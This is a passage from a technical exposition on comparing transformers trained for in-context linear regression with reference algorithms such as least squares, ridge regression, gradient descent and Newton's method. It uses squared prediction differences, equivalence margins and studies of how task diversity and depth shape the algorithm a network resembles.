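Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s, label noise of variance σ² adds a variance of σ²/s to the OLS weight and σ²s/(s + λ)² to the ridge weight. With σ = λ = 1 and s = 40, the average eigenvalue for 40 standard normal inputs, these variances are 0.025 and 0.024. With s = 0.1, they are 10 and 0.08. Eigenvalues that small are common when n is close to d, so noisy labels and few examples together separate the methods far better than noise alone.

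Noise also determines which penalty is best. Suppose each true weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the prior variance. After the examples are known, the log of the probability density of w is, up to a constant,

−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²).

Multiplying by −2σ² turns this into ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², so the ridge weights are the most probable weights given the data. The distribution of w given the data is normal, so the ridge weights are also its mean, and the ridge prediction is the average label given the training set and the query. This average is called the posterior mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes linear regression as a useful test case partly because this statistically correct answer is known.

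Akyürek and colleagues use this result to design a sharper test, in which they vary σ² and τ² and compare the transformer with ridge regression at several penalties. If the transformer computes the posterior mean, the penalty that fits it best should follow σ²/τ². For example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise while τ² stays fixed should make the best-fitting penalty four times as large. A fixed penalty might match the transformer at one noise level by chance, but it could not keep matching as the ratio changed.

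### The distribution of inputs and queries

Standard normal inputs hide some differences between algorithms because they vary equally in all directions. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. They prove that with standard normal inputs, the version with the lowest training loss computes one ordinary gradient step. If the inputs have covariance Σ and the true weights have covariance Σ⁻¹, the best version instead multiplies the gradient by Σ⁻¹, a correction known as preconditioning. The two steps are the same when Σ is the identity matrix, so testing whether a network applies the correction requires inputs with unequal variances or correlated coordinates.

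Unequal variances also separate fast methods from slow ones. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compare a transformer with gradient descent and with iterative Newton's method. Newton's method keeps an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX, improves it by the update

M ← 2M − MSM,

and predicts with the weights MXᵀy. Suppose S has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and gradient descent uses a step size of 1/100. Each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the slow direction, and reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes 459 steps. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at every iteration. If M starts at I/100, nine iterations are enough. With two equal eigenvalues, gradient descent with the right step size would finish in one step, and the comparison would show nothing.

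In Fu and colleagues' version, half of the input directions have variance 100 and half have variance 1. Each prompt has its own random orientation, so no fixed preconditioner stored in the network's weights could suit every prompt. Gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps to converge on these inputs, while 21 Newton iterations perform about as well as the 12-layer transformer.

Query points can separate algorithms too. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and has a limited memory. Its error on new queries is about the same as that of five iterations of Newton's method. They then queried it on inputs whose labels had already appeared in the prompt. The LSTM does better on recent examples than on early ones, like an algorithm that updates its weights after each example. Five Newton iterations have the same average error on both, so the LSTM does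 not compute the same function.

### Why a well-trained network must match the optimal predictor

On the distribution for which it is optimal, the posterior mean has a special relationship with SPD. Write m(D, x) for the average label given the training set D and the query x, and A for any other algorithm. Then

E[(y − A)²] = E[(y − m)²] + 2E[(y − m)(m − A)] + E[(m − A)²].

Once D and x are fixed, m − A is a fixed number and y − m averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the SPD between A and the posterior mean. Therefore

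expected squared error of A = expected squared error of the posterior mean + SPD(A, posterior mean).

The result holds whether or not the query's label contains noise, since independent noise adds σ² to both errors. It holds only if the training sets and queries come from the distribution that the posterior mean assumes. Mahankali and colleagues prove the same identity for their one-layer transformer, whose loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between its implied weights and the ridge weights with λ = σ².

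The example with n = 1 and d = 8 gives a check. Without noise, the posterior mean is minimum-norm OLS, which recovers the true weights in only one of the eight directions and so has an expected squared error of 7. The error of a gradient step with step size α is

E‖w − αy₁x₁‖² = 8 − 16α + 80α².

Subtracting 7 leaves 1 − 16α + 80α², which is the SPD calculated earlier. At α = 0.1, the error is 7.2 and the SPD is 0.2. As the noise goes to zero, Mahankali and colleagues' formula for the best step size also gives 1/(d + 2) = 0.1.

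The identity can also give distances that are hard to calculate directly. Let d = 8 and σ = τ = 1, with errors measured against the noise-free label. With ten examples, OLS has an expected error of 8, and one gradient step with α = 0.05 has an expected error of 4. Ridge with λ = 1 is the posterior mean, so its expected error is also at most 4. The SPD between OLS and ridge is therefore at least 4. With 40 examples, it is at most 0.011, more than 300 times smaller.

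Training reduces a network's expected squared error, and no algorithm has a lower error than the posterior mean. If a network's error exceeds that minimum by 0.08, its SPD from the posterior mean is exactly 0.08, however it computes its predictions. Finding that a well-trained network agrees with the posterior mean on its training distribution therefore confirms only that training worked, which the loss had already shown.

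This holds separately for each number of examples, but a training loss usually averages over them. If the average excess error over 40 prompt lengths is 0.001, the SPD at one length could be as high as 0.04 if the network were optimal at the others. Plotting SPD against n can therefore show a weakness that the average loss hides.

A network's agreement with an algorithm that is not optimal needs a different explanation. The one-layer network that Mahankali and colleagues study cannot compute the inverse in the ridge formula, because its output is only a sum of products of inputs and labels. They prove that its loss also equals a different constant plus the average squared distance between its weights and those of the best gradient step. Minimising the loss therefore makes the network match that step, even though ridge would have a lower error. This match with gradient descent follows from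 the architecture's limits and the training distribution.

Mahankali and colleagues extend their proof to labels from nonlinear functions, including randomly initialised neural networks, as long as neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the sign of the function changes the distribution of functions. The best one-layer network still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, although the step size may differ. An experimenter who replaced linear labels with such functions would therefore find the same kind of algorithm again, but this would reflect the architecture and would not show that the network is biased towards linear regression.

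### Tuned references

Fitting ridge regression's penalty, or gradient descent's step size and number of steps, to the network can only bring the reference closer to it. The table gives the normalised SPD between OLS and one gradient step in eight dimensions without noise. The first set of values uses one step size for all n, and the second uses the best step size for each n, which is 1/(n + 9).

| Examples n | α = 0.1 throughout | α chosen for each n |
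|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 0.18 |

At n = 40, the extra freedom reduces the distance by a factor of almost 70, but if the prompts go up to 40 examples, it also replaces one fitted parameter with 40. A preconditioner adds even more, because a general 8 × 8 matrix has 64 entries. If two references are equally close to a network, the one with fewer fitted parameters is the better explanation, so anyone reporting the distance should also report the number of fitted parameters.

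Choosing parameters and measuring the distance on the same sample also tends to make the distance look too small. If 20 references all had a true SPD of 0.2, and independent estimates of each had a standard error of 0.0095, the smallest of the 20 estimates would average about 0.18. To avoid this bias, an experimenter can choose the parameters on one set of draws and estimate the SPD on another. Using separate draws does not remove the advantage of a flexible family, however. Ridge regression includes OLS as λ goes to zero and the zero predictor as λ goes to infinity, so on any data its best member is at least as close as either of them.

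The number of steps is a particularly powerful free parameter because adjusting it can make two different algorithms match. If Newton's method starts with M = tI, then k iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps of size t from zero. In every direction, the fraction of the error remaining starts at 1 − ts, and each Newton iteration squares it, so k iterations raise it to the power 2ᵏ. Each gradient step multiplies the error by 1 − ts, so 2ᵏ steps leave the same fraction. A network that matches ten Newton iterations therefore also matches 1,024 gradient steps, and no choice of data can separate the two.

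Fu and colleagues face a version of this problem because, for each layer of the transformer, they select the number of steps at which a reference's predictions are most similar to those read out from that layer. Their Newton iteration starts from a multiple of S, so its correspondence with gradient descent is not exact, but with enough steps gradient descent still reaches comparable similarity at the later layers. They instead argue for Newton's method from how the selected number of steps grows, which is roughly in proportion to the layer number for Newton's method and exponentially for gradient descent. BFGS, which also uses curvature, shows a proportional trend too, so they claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind. This is a reasonable use of a tuned reference, because the evidence comes from a pattern across layers that they did not fit.

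### How small is small enough

With enough draws, a trained network's SPD from any formula will be distinguishable from zero, so the useful question is whether it is small enough to ignore. Statisticians use equivalence testing for such questions. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that data cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, but they can rule out effects larger than a chosen bound. Researchers have to fix this bound, or margin, before examining the data, since otherwise they could set it just above their estimate.

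Most equivalence tests use an upper and a lower margin because a difference can be positive or negative. SPD cannot be negative, so it needs only an upper margin. We conclude that the algorithms are equivalent if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, which is the estimated SPD plus 1.645 standard errors, is below the margin. If the limit is above the margin but the estimate is below it, the data are inconclusive. Lakens notes that narrower margins require larger samples. The test also needs a reliable standard error, so it fails for OLS on noisy labels near n = d.

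Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because statistics does not determine it. *baymedr*, which presents software for equivalence tests and related designs, leaves the choice to experts in the subject or to regulators. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest several ways to choose a margin. Their example from physiology, which carries over well, bases it on the size of the change that a rival explanation requires. A drug weakens a muscle, and one possible cause is a rise in acidity. Earlier work suggests that a change of about 0.3 pH units would be needed to produce the effect, so they propose a margin of 0.1. A measured change within that margin would count against acidity as a sufficient explanation.

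For SPD, the distance between two references plays the same role. The square root of SPD obeys the triangle inequality, so a network must be closer to OLS than to a rival if its SPD from OLS is less than a quarter of the SPD between OLS and the rival. That quarter is therefore a suitable margin. With one example in eight dimensions, the nearest gradient step has an SPD of 0.2 from OLS, which gives a margin of 0.05. Suppose a network has an estimated SPD of 0.03 from OLS with a standard error of 0.004. The upper limit is 0.037, which is below the margin, so the network is closer to OLS than to any single gradient step. To exclude ridge with λ = 0.1 in the same way, the limit would have to be below about 0.0001.

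The same threshold can be strict at one n and lenient at another. Akyürek and colleagues report a normalised SPD below 0.01 between their transformer and OLS for almost any number of examples. At n = 1, the margin against the nearest gradient step is 0.05/8, or about 0.006, so a value just under 0.01 would be too large to establish agreement with OLS. At n = 7, the nearest gradient step is at a normalised distance of 0.44 and the margin is 0.11, so a value of 0.01 is small enough. To claim agreement at every n from 1 to 7, a researcher should check that the upper limit is below the margin at each n.

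When theory gives no margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. This makes sense for experiments with human participants, who are expensive to recruit. But in a simulated comparison, another million draws may take very little compute, so the margin would depend mainly on how long the computer ran.

Another useful comparison is with a second network trained in the same way from a different random seed. If the SPD between the two networks is as large as the SPD from either to OLS, then OLS predicts each network's outputs at least as well as the other network does. The two networks can still work differently inside. For example, in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, the fourth of several trained networks may not perform a division in the layer where the hand-built version does.

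The comparison between seeds can also show whether the reference leaves out something systematic. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gaps between each network's prediction and OLS. The SPD between the networks is

E[g₁²] + E[g₂²] − 2E[g₁g₂].

Suppose each network has an SPD of 0.08 from OLS. If their gaps are unrelated random errors that average zero, the SPD between the networks is 0.16. If the SPD between them is only 0.02, then E[g₁g₂] is 0.07 and the gaps have a correlation of about 0.9, so both networks depart from OLS in nearly the same way. Some other algorithm would then describe them better than OLS, even if 0.08 is below the margin.

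## What the measure found in transformers trained on linear regression

The first experiments on the regression test bed compared errors rather than predictions. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs and plotted its squared error, divided by the dimension d, beside that of minimum-norm least squares and two cruder methods. One averages the labels of the nearest training inputs. The other estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is the same as one gradient step from zero with step size 1/n. The transformer's error stays close to that of least squares for every number of examples they tried, and well below that of the other two methods. Its normalised error is 0.02 with 20 examples, where least squares becomes exact, and 0.0006 with 40.

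Two algorithms can have equal errors and still make different predictions. With one noise-free training example in eight dimensions, gradient steps of size 0.05 and 0.15 both have an expected squared error of 7.4, because one is too short by as much as the other is too long. But the longer step's predictions are always three times those of the shorter one, and the SPD between them is 0.8, twice the distance of either from OLS.

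Garg and colleagues' result is stronger than this example might suggest, because least squares is the optimal predictor in their setting. With 20 or more examples, OLS returns the true label, so the transformer's squared error is also its squared distance from OLS. Its normalised SPD from OLS is therefore 0.02 at n = 20 and 0.0006 at n = 40. Labels are typically about 4.5 in size, and the transformer's predictions typically differ from those of OLS by 0.63 at n = 20 and 0.11 at n = 40.

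With fewer than 20 examples, the SPD equals the vertical distance between the two error curves, by the excess-error identity, but that distance is hard to measure accurately. If e is the error of OLS on a prompt and g is the gap between the two predictions, the transformer's squared error is e² + 2eg + g². The middle term averages to zero over all prompts but not over a finite sample, and when g is small it is usually much larger in magnitude than g². Averaging g² directly avoids this sampling noise.

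Over 1,280 prompts, the transformer's sensitivity also points in almost exactly the right direction, along the part of w that the examples determine. This holds whether n is above or below 20. The cosine used to compare directions doesn't measure length, but a sensitivity of the wrong length would have raised the error.

### Direct comparison with the textbook methods

Akyürek and colleagues measured the gaps in eight dimensions. They searched over networks with 1 to 16 layers, 1 to 8 attention heads and hidden sizes from 16 to 1,024. The hidden size is the length of the vector the network keeps for each position in the prompt. The network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, four heads and a hidden size of 512. They trained it for 500,000 steps on prompts of 40 noise-free pairs, drawing the regression weights and inputs from a standard normal distribution.

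For almost any number of examples, the normalised SPD between this network and OLS is below 0.01, and so is the normalised difference in implied weights. Ridge regression, one gradient step and one pass of stochastic gradient descent fit the network less well, and the two nearest-neighbour methods fit it especially poorly. With fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions are still close to those of the minimum-norm fit. These results are for prompts from the training distribution. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on specialised models, cites a finding that transformers trained for this task fail when the prompt distribution shifts.

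The match is expected because, by the excess-error identity, choosing the network with the lowest validation loss amounts to choosing the one closest to OLS. The measurements add the size of the remaining gap at each n.

Part of that gap is nonlinear. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear function to the network's predictions and computed R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the fit explains. In the underdetermined region, R² rises gradually as examples are added, so the network's predictor is not purely linear when it has seen only a few. A lower R² is compatible with a small SPD. With one example, OLS predictions have a normalised mean square of 1/8, so a nonlinear remainder of 0.01 would reduce R² to about 0.92, compared with about 0.99 for the same remainder with seven examples. OLS, ridge and the gradient methods all return linear predictors, so none of them can account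 for the remainder.

A smaller experiment shows why it helps to measure predictions as well as weights. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a trained linear-attention network 50 examples with a single input variable and queries it at 100 points. The output lies close to the least-squares line. The paper splits this output into one contribution with the least-squares slope but a slightly different intercept, and another that corrects the intercept. Comparing slopes alone would not have distinguished the first contribution from the complete solution.

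### Noisy labels

Without noise, a network could match OLS because it always picks the smallest weights that fit the examples exactly, or because it computes the posterior mean. Akyürek and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in a second experiment, with noisy labels. For every combination of noise variance σ² and prior variance τ² they tried, ridge regression was closest to the transformer when its penalty was σ²/τ², the value that gives the posterior mean. The match with OLS is then the special case in which the noise goes to zero.

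The differences between neighbouring penalties can be small. With one example in eight dimensions and σ = τ = 1, the normalised SPD between ridge with λ = 1 and ridge with λ = 2 is only about 0.0016. A network could be further than that from both and still reveal the right penalty. Write T for the network's prediction, m for the posterior mean and R for ridge at some other penalty. Then

E[(T − R)²] = E[(T − m)²] + E[(m − R)²] + 2E[(T − m)(m − R)].

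If the network's departures from m are unrelated to the effect of changing the penalty, the last term is zero. The network's inaccuracy then adds the same amount to every distance, so the correct penalty still gives the smallest distance. The ranking of penalties is therefore more robust than the ranking of unrelated algorithms, whose distances may differ for many reasons.

With Gaussian weights, however, the posterior mean is a ridge predictor, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would follow the posterior mean outside the ridge family. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) tests this by drawing the weights from an equal mixture of two Gaussian distributions, in ten dimensions. The posterior mean then depends on how probable each distribution is given the examples. The transformer's errors are smaller than those of OLS and agree with those of the mixture's posterior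 mean at all context lengths. Equal errors imply equal predictions here, up to sampling error, because only the posterior mean achieves the minimum expected squared error.

The noise level can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) trains networks with linear attention on prompts whose noise variance is unknown, and the networks do better than the standard baselines. According to its analysis, the layers carry out an elaborate form of gradient descent that adjusts its step size to the noise. As with Bai and colleagues' transformer, no fixed ridge penalty would describe such a network.

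### The phases of depth

In their third experiment, Akyürek and colleagues went back to noise-free labels and varied the number of layers. At each depth, they averaged SPD over the underdetermined region and found the nearest reference algorithm.

- Networks with one layer are nearest to a single gradient step, although Akyürek and colleagues note that the fit is poor in absolute terms.
- Networks with two to four layers are nearest to ridge regression.
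- Networks with eight or more layers are nearest to OLS.

They call the changes "algorithmic phase transitions" and see a similar shift when they vary the hidden size. A network needs a hidden size of at least 16 to come close to a ridge-like solution in eight dimensions, and at least 32 in sixteen. Their hand-built ridge network stores far more, on the order of d² numbers (64 and 256 for these dimensions). Fu and colleagues later found a similar requirement in 20 dimensions, where a 12-layer network with one head can imitate OLS with a hidden size of 32 or 64 but not with a smaller one. Fu and colleagues' construction for Newton's method needs only on the order of d numbers, which fits these results better.

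For each depth in the depth plot, Akyürek and colleagues picked the best hidden size, number of heads and learning rate, so neighbouring points can differ in width as well as depth. They also tested nothing between four and eight layers. The same limits apply to their follow-up experiment, in which they searched for the smallest network closer to OLS than to ridge with λ = 0.1, for each of seven problem dimensions from 1 to 20. One head is always enough, while the required depth and hidden size rise in steps. But they tried only six depths and six hidden sizes, so even a requirement that grew smoothly would appear as steps.

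Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best single layer of linear attention takes one gradient step, which gives the one-layer result some support. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (2025) cites another proof that training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches this optimum. Akyürek and colleagues' networks use softmax attention and feed-forward blocks, which can compute other functions, so the proofs do not apply to them directly. This may be why one gradient step is the nearest reference algorithm but not a good fit.

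### Phases without a change of algorithm

A single algorithm can pass through the same sequence of nearest references. Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 10 and 1, the labels contain no noise, and the true weights and the queries are standard normal. Each method recovers a fraction of the true weight in each direction, and the SPD between two methods on these inputs is the sum of the squared differences between their fractions. OLS recovers all of the weight in both directions. Ridge with λ = 1 recovers 10/11 in the first direction and 1/2 in the second. Gradient descent with step size 1/10 recovers all of the first direction in one step and 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the second after k steps.

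The table compares k steps of gradient descent with the three references.

| Steps k | SPD from one step | SPD from ridge | SPD from OLS | Nearest reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.810 | one step |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.531 | one step |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.430 | ridge |
| 7 | 0.178 | 0.009 | 0.229 | ridge |
| 12 | 0.381 | 0.056 | 0.080 | ridge |
| 13 | 0.417 | 0.069 | 0.065 | OLS |
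| 40 | 0.784 | 0.244 | 0.0002 | OLS |

The algorithm is the same in every row and never applies a penalty. It is nearest to ridge from 4 to 12 steps because, like ridge, it has recovered most of the weight in the direction where the inputs vary a lot, but only part of the weight in the direction where they vary less. The nearest reference changes from ridge to OLS between 12 and 13 steps, although the SPD between these two predictors is only 0.0008.

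Newton's method behaves in the same way, since k iterations from M = I/10 match 2ᵏ of these gradient steps. It is nearest to a single gradient step after zero or one iterations, to ridge after two or three, and to OLS after four or more. These phases resemble those seen as the transformers get deeper. The resemblance doesn't prove that the networks run gradient descent or Newton's method, but it makes three successive labels weak evidence for three algorithms.

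Fitting the ridge penalty separately at each depth would give better evidence. If networks with two to four layers computed ridge regression with a particular λ, the best-fitting penalty should be the same for all of them. For unfinished gradient descent, it should fall as the number of steps grows. In the example, it falls from about 1.5 at four steps to about 0.4 at twelve. An experimenter could also measure the SPD between networks of neighbouring depths, at every depth from one to eight, without using any references. An abrupt switch should appear as one distance much larger than those on either side.

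### Gradual convergence in later work

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) gives a theory of how the distance from OLS changes with depth for linear attention. It covers networks whose L layers share the same weights, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. When the inputs and true weights are both standard normal, the trained network has the same loss as L gradient steps with the best step size. The final losses of their networks trained in 32 dimensions agree well with this prediction.

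When the number of examples equals the number of dimensions and there is no noise, OLS has zero error, so the loss is again the normalised SPD from OLS. Their formula for L layers then reduces to the binomial coefficient "2L choose L" divided by 4ᴸ. It gives 0.50 for one layer, 0.38 for two, 0.27 for four, 0.20 for eight and 0.14 for sixteen. The network approaches OLS smoothly and slowly as layers are added, and its method does not change at any depth.

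Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer has a normalised SPD from OLS of 0.02 when n = d = 20. Twelve gradient steps, one per layer, would leave an SPD of at least about 0.16 with a shared step size, or at least 1/13 (about 0.08) with a different preset step size in each layer. Both minimums are for the limit of many dimensions and are only approximate at d = 20, but the transformer's SPD is well below them. A network that took one plain gradient step per layer would be very unlikely to come so close to OLS.

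Fu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the intermediate layers of a 12-layer transformer, trained as Garg and colleagues trained theirs. They freeze the network and train a new readout for each layer. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and the last few layers essentially match OLS. Three more Newton iterations correspond to about eight times as many gradient descent steps. Fu and colleagues measure similarity with the cosine between the two methods' errors over a prompt and the cosine between their implied weights. Neither cosine depends on the size of the errors or weights.

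The layers of a deep network are not equivalent to shallow networks trained separately, because a two-layer network has to produce its best prediction by layer 2, while layer 2 of a 12-layer network only has to produce something useful for layer 3. Fu and colleagues' results therefore make a gradual explanation of the depth phases more plausible without testing it directly. The same is true of *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026), which trains GPT-2-style networks on random nonlinear functions. It compares them with kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge that fits curves using a measure of similarity between inputs. For all three input distributions tested, the networks' prediction errors and implied weights move towards those of the exact method layer by layer.

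The set of reference algorithms from 2022 also looks incomplete now. Akyürek and colleagues' linear references were only single gradient steps, one stochastic pass and closed-form solutions. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a linear, attention-only transformer to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes predicting a single missing label. From the trained weights they extracted one update rule that recurs in three computational settings, and they proved that on full-batch problems it converges at a second-order rate, as Newton's method does. A network that stopped partway through such an iteration had no exact match among the 2022 references.

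None of these later papers uses SPD to repeat the original sweep over depth. Bordelon and colleagues compare losses, Fu and colleagues compare cosines, and Lutz and colleagues work from the weights. Large networks again matched OLS in the new experiments, but none of these papers tests whether Akyürek and colleagues' two- to four-layer networks compute ridge regression or are only partway to OLS.

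The depth at which a network comes close to OLS also depends on the test bed. Bordelon and colleagues show that with standard normal inputs, a single layer of linear attention is as good as many once the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions. Forty examples in eight dimensions are not enough, because the best single gradient step is still at a normalised SPD of 0.18 from OLS. If the input covariance changes from prompt to prompt, extra layers help at any prompt length.

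The benefit of depth also depends on the distribution of the true weights. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) study very long prompts and hold fixed the total amount of information that the layers can pass between positions. With Gaussian weights, one wide layer does as well as several narrow ones. The uncertainty that remains after a measurement doesn't depend on its result, so using an earlier layer's result doesn't help a later layer. When the weights are drawn from a branching tree, the result at one branch determines which coordinates are worth measuring next. Deeper networks do better in this case, and the ones Raj and Reddy trained take measurements in the order that the theory predicts.

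## Models whose predictions lie between two algorithms

In most of the experiments so far, every training prompt used a new weight vector, so a network could do well only by learning to fit tasks that were not in its training data. If the prompts reuse a fixed list of K weight vectors, a network can also do well by learning the list. This gives two reference algorithms, and a trained network's predictions often fall between those of the two.

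### Memorising and generalising

Let v₁, …, v_K be the listed vectors, each drawn once from a standard normal distribution, and let the labels contain noise of variance σ². The memorising predictor M averages the listed vectors according to how well each one fits the examples in the prompt:

w_M = q₁v₁ + … + q_K v_K, with qᵢ = exp(−‖y − Xvᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − Xvⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

Researchers also call it the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator. The generalising predictor G ignores the list and uses ridge regression with penalty σ²:

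w_G = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

M and G are both posterior means. M's prior for the prompt's weight vector is uniform over the K vectors on the list, and G's is the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the list contains only (1, 1) and (2, 1), σ is 1, and the only example is the input (1, 2) with label 5. The listed vectors predict 3 and 4, with errors of 2 and 1. Their shares are proportional to e⁻² and e^(−1/2), which gives 0.18 and 0.82, so w_M is (1.82, 1). Ridge gives (5/6, 10/6), as before. At the query (1, 0), M predicts 1.82 and G predicts 0.83. If the true weights are (1, 2), which is not on the list, further examples move G's weights closer to (1, 2). M's weights converge to (1, 1), the nearest listed vector, so its expected squared error stays near 1 however long the prompt is.

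On prompts from the listed tasks, M has the lowest possible error. By the excess-error identity, a network's extra loss on these prompts equals its SPD from M, and SPD(G, M) is the extra loss ridge incurs by ignoring the list. Successful training should therefore make a network match M, so if it matches G instead, that needs another explanation.

### The number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared a transformer with both predictors while varying K in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used eight dimensions, prompts of 16 pairs and a noise variance of 0.25, and averaged the normalised SPD over all prompt lengths. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matches M's error on the training tasks and does badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moves away from M and towards ridge. At 32,768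 tasks, it does as well as ridge even on weight vectors midway between two listed ones, where M still fails.

They then increased the number of training prompts, through longer training or larger batches, without adding tasks. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this moved the network closer to M. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, a point Raventós and colleagues call the task diversity threshold. Above it, the extra prompts moved the network closer to ridge, on training tasks as well as new ones, although more training on the same tasks might be expected to move any network towards M.

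Even if the network cannot store so many vectors precisely, that is not enough to explain its success on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation with a blurred version of M, which replaces each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud. They chose the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, and the transformer still does better than this predictor on those tasks.

The threshold rises roughly in proportion to the input dimension d, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at d = 8 to 2¹⁶ at d = 32. A smaller network has a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks at d = 8, and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowers it further.

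### Networks that approach ridge and then leave it

The algorithm a network most resembles can also change during training. When Raventós and colleagues trained networks on fewer tasks than the threshold, the distance from ridge first fell, then rose as the networks' predictions moved towards M. The 2023 paper *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* reported a matching rise and fall in performance on new tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) named this pattern "transient ridge" and studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*.

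Their main transformer has two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They trained it in eight dimensions for 150,000 steps at each of many values of K, and the outcomes fall into three ranges:

- With 128 tasks or fewer, the trained network approximates M.
- With 182 or 256 tasks, it ends somewhere between M and ridge.
- With 362 tasks or more, it approximates ridge.

Transient ridge appears below the threshold, from 16 to 128 tasks. The network's loss on new tasks falls towards ridge's loss, then climbs to M's. It starts to climb after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. With very few tasks, the network moves to M without first approaching ridge.

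The change from M to ridge comes at a much smaller K than in the earlier experiments, where the threshold was above 16,000. The two groups used different architectures, noise levels and training schedules. They also located the threshold differently. Raventós and colleagues looked for the K at which the effect of extra training reverses, while Carroll and colleagues looked at where each network ended up after training.

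Carroll and colleagues also checked whether the contrast between M and ridge appears without specifying either predictor in advance. They recorded the predictions of every saved network on 512 fixed prompts and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction lined up with the difference between M and ridge, which is good evidence that the contrast matters during training. But the first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so two networks can look close on a plot of those directions and still make different predictions. Carroll and colleagues warn that this method can produce curved paths even from random drift, and they trust the turn away from ridge only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same time.

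Predictions after two, three and four examples contribute most to the second direction. With longer prompts, M and ridge nearly agree on the training tasks, so averaging over all prompt lengths dilutes the difference between them.

Carroll and colleagues propose that the phenomenon results from a trade-off between loss and complexity. Training reaches ridge first because it is the simpler solution, and eventually favours M because M has a lower loss on the training tasks. They estimate complexity from how much the loss rises when the network's parameters are disturbed. For networks that end near M, this estimate grows with the number of tasks and exceeds the value for ridge at around the K where transient ridge begins. However, the theory they draw on implies that networks should always move away from ridge eventually, and above the threshold they never did. They consider limited capacity,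 too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible explanations, but leave the question open.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the two extremes in a simplified model with ten input dimensions. With 10 training tasks, the test loss rises during training, and with 100 it falls steadily. The training loss falls in both cases, so it does not indicate which kind of solution is developing.

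### Relative distance

To place networks between the two predictors, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine three distances into one score. For a network h, they compute

r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M)

and define the relative distance as (r + 1)/2. Here d(·, ·) is a distance between predictors, not the input dimension. The score is 0 if the network equals G and 1 if it equals M.

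They apply it in three settings, each with its own version of the two predictors. In "balls and urns", a prompt is a sequence of balls drawn with replacement from one urn, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. M infers which training urns could have produced the sequence, while G uses the proportions seen so far, after adding one to each count. The second setting is linear regression. In the third, classification, a prompt pairs noisy items with labels and ends with a noisy copy of one of them. M takes the label from the items seen in training, and G copies it from similar items in the prompt.

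For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues map the score against the number of tasks (4 to 4,096) and the number of training steps (usually up to 100,000). The maps look alike, with networks trained on few tasks close to M and those trained on many close to G. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network starts closer to G and moves towards M during training, as Carroll and colleagues found for regression.

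If d is the squared prediction difference, the score has a simple meaning. Consider all mixtures pM + (1 − p)G, which form a straight line through the two predictors. Expanding the squares shows that (r + 1)/2 is exactly the p whose mixture is closest to the network. What remains is

SPD(h, closest mixture) = SPD(h, G) − p² · SPD(G, M).

This remainder cancels out of the score, so the score measures the network's position along the line but not its distance from the line. The table compares three networks when d(G, M) = 1. Its distances are square roots of SPD, but its last column is an SPD.

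| Network | Distance from G | Distance from M | Relative distance | SPD from closest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages G and M equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses G on a random half of prompts, M on the rest | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Far from both | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 24.75 |

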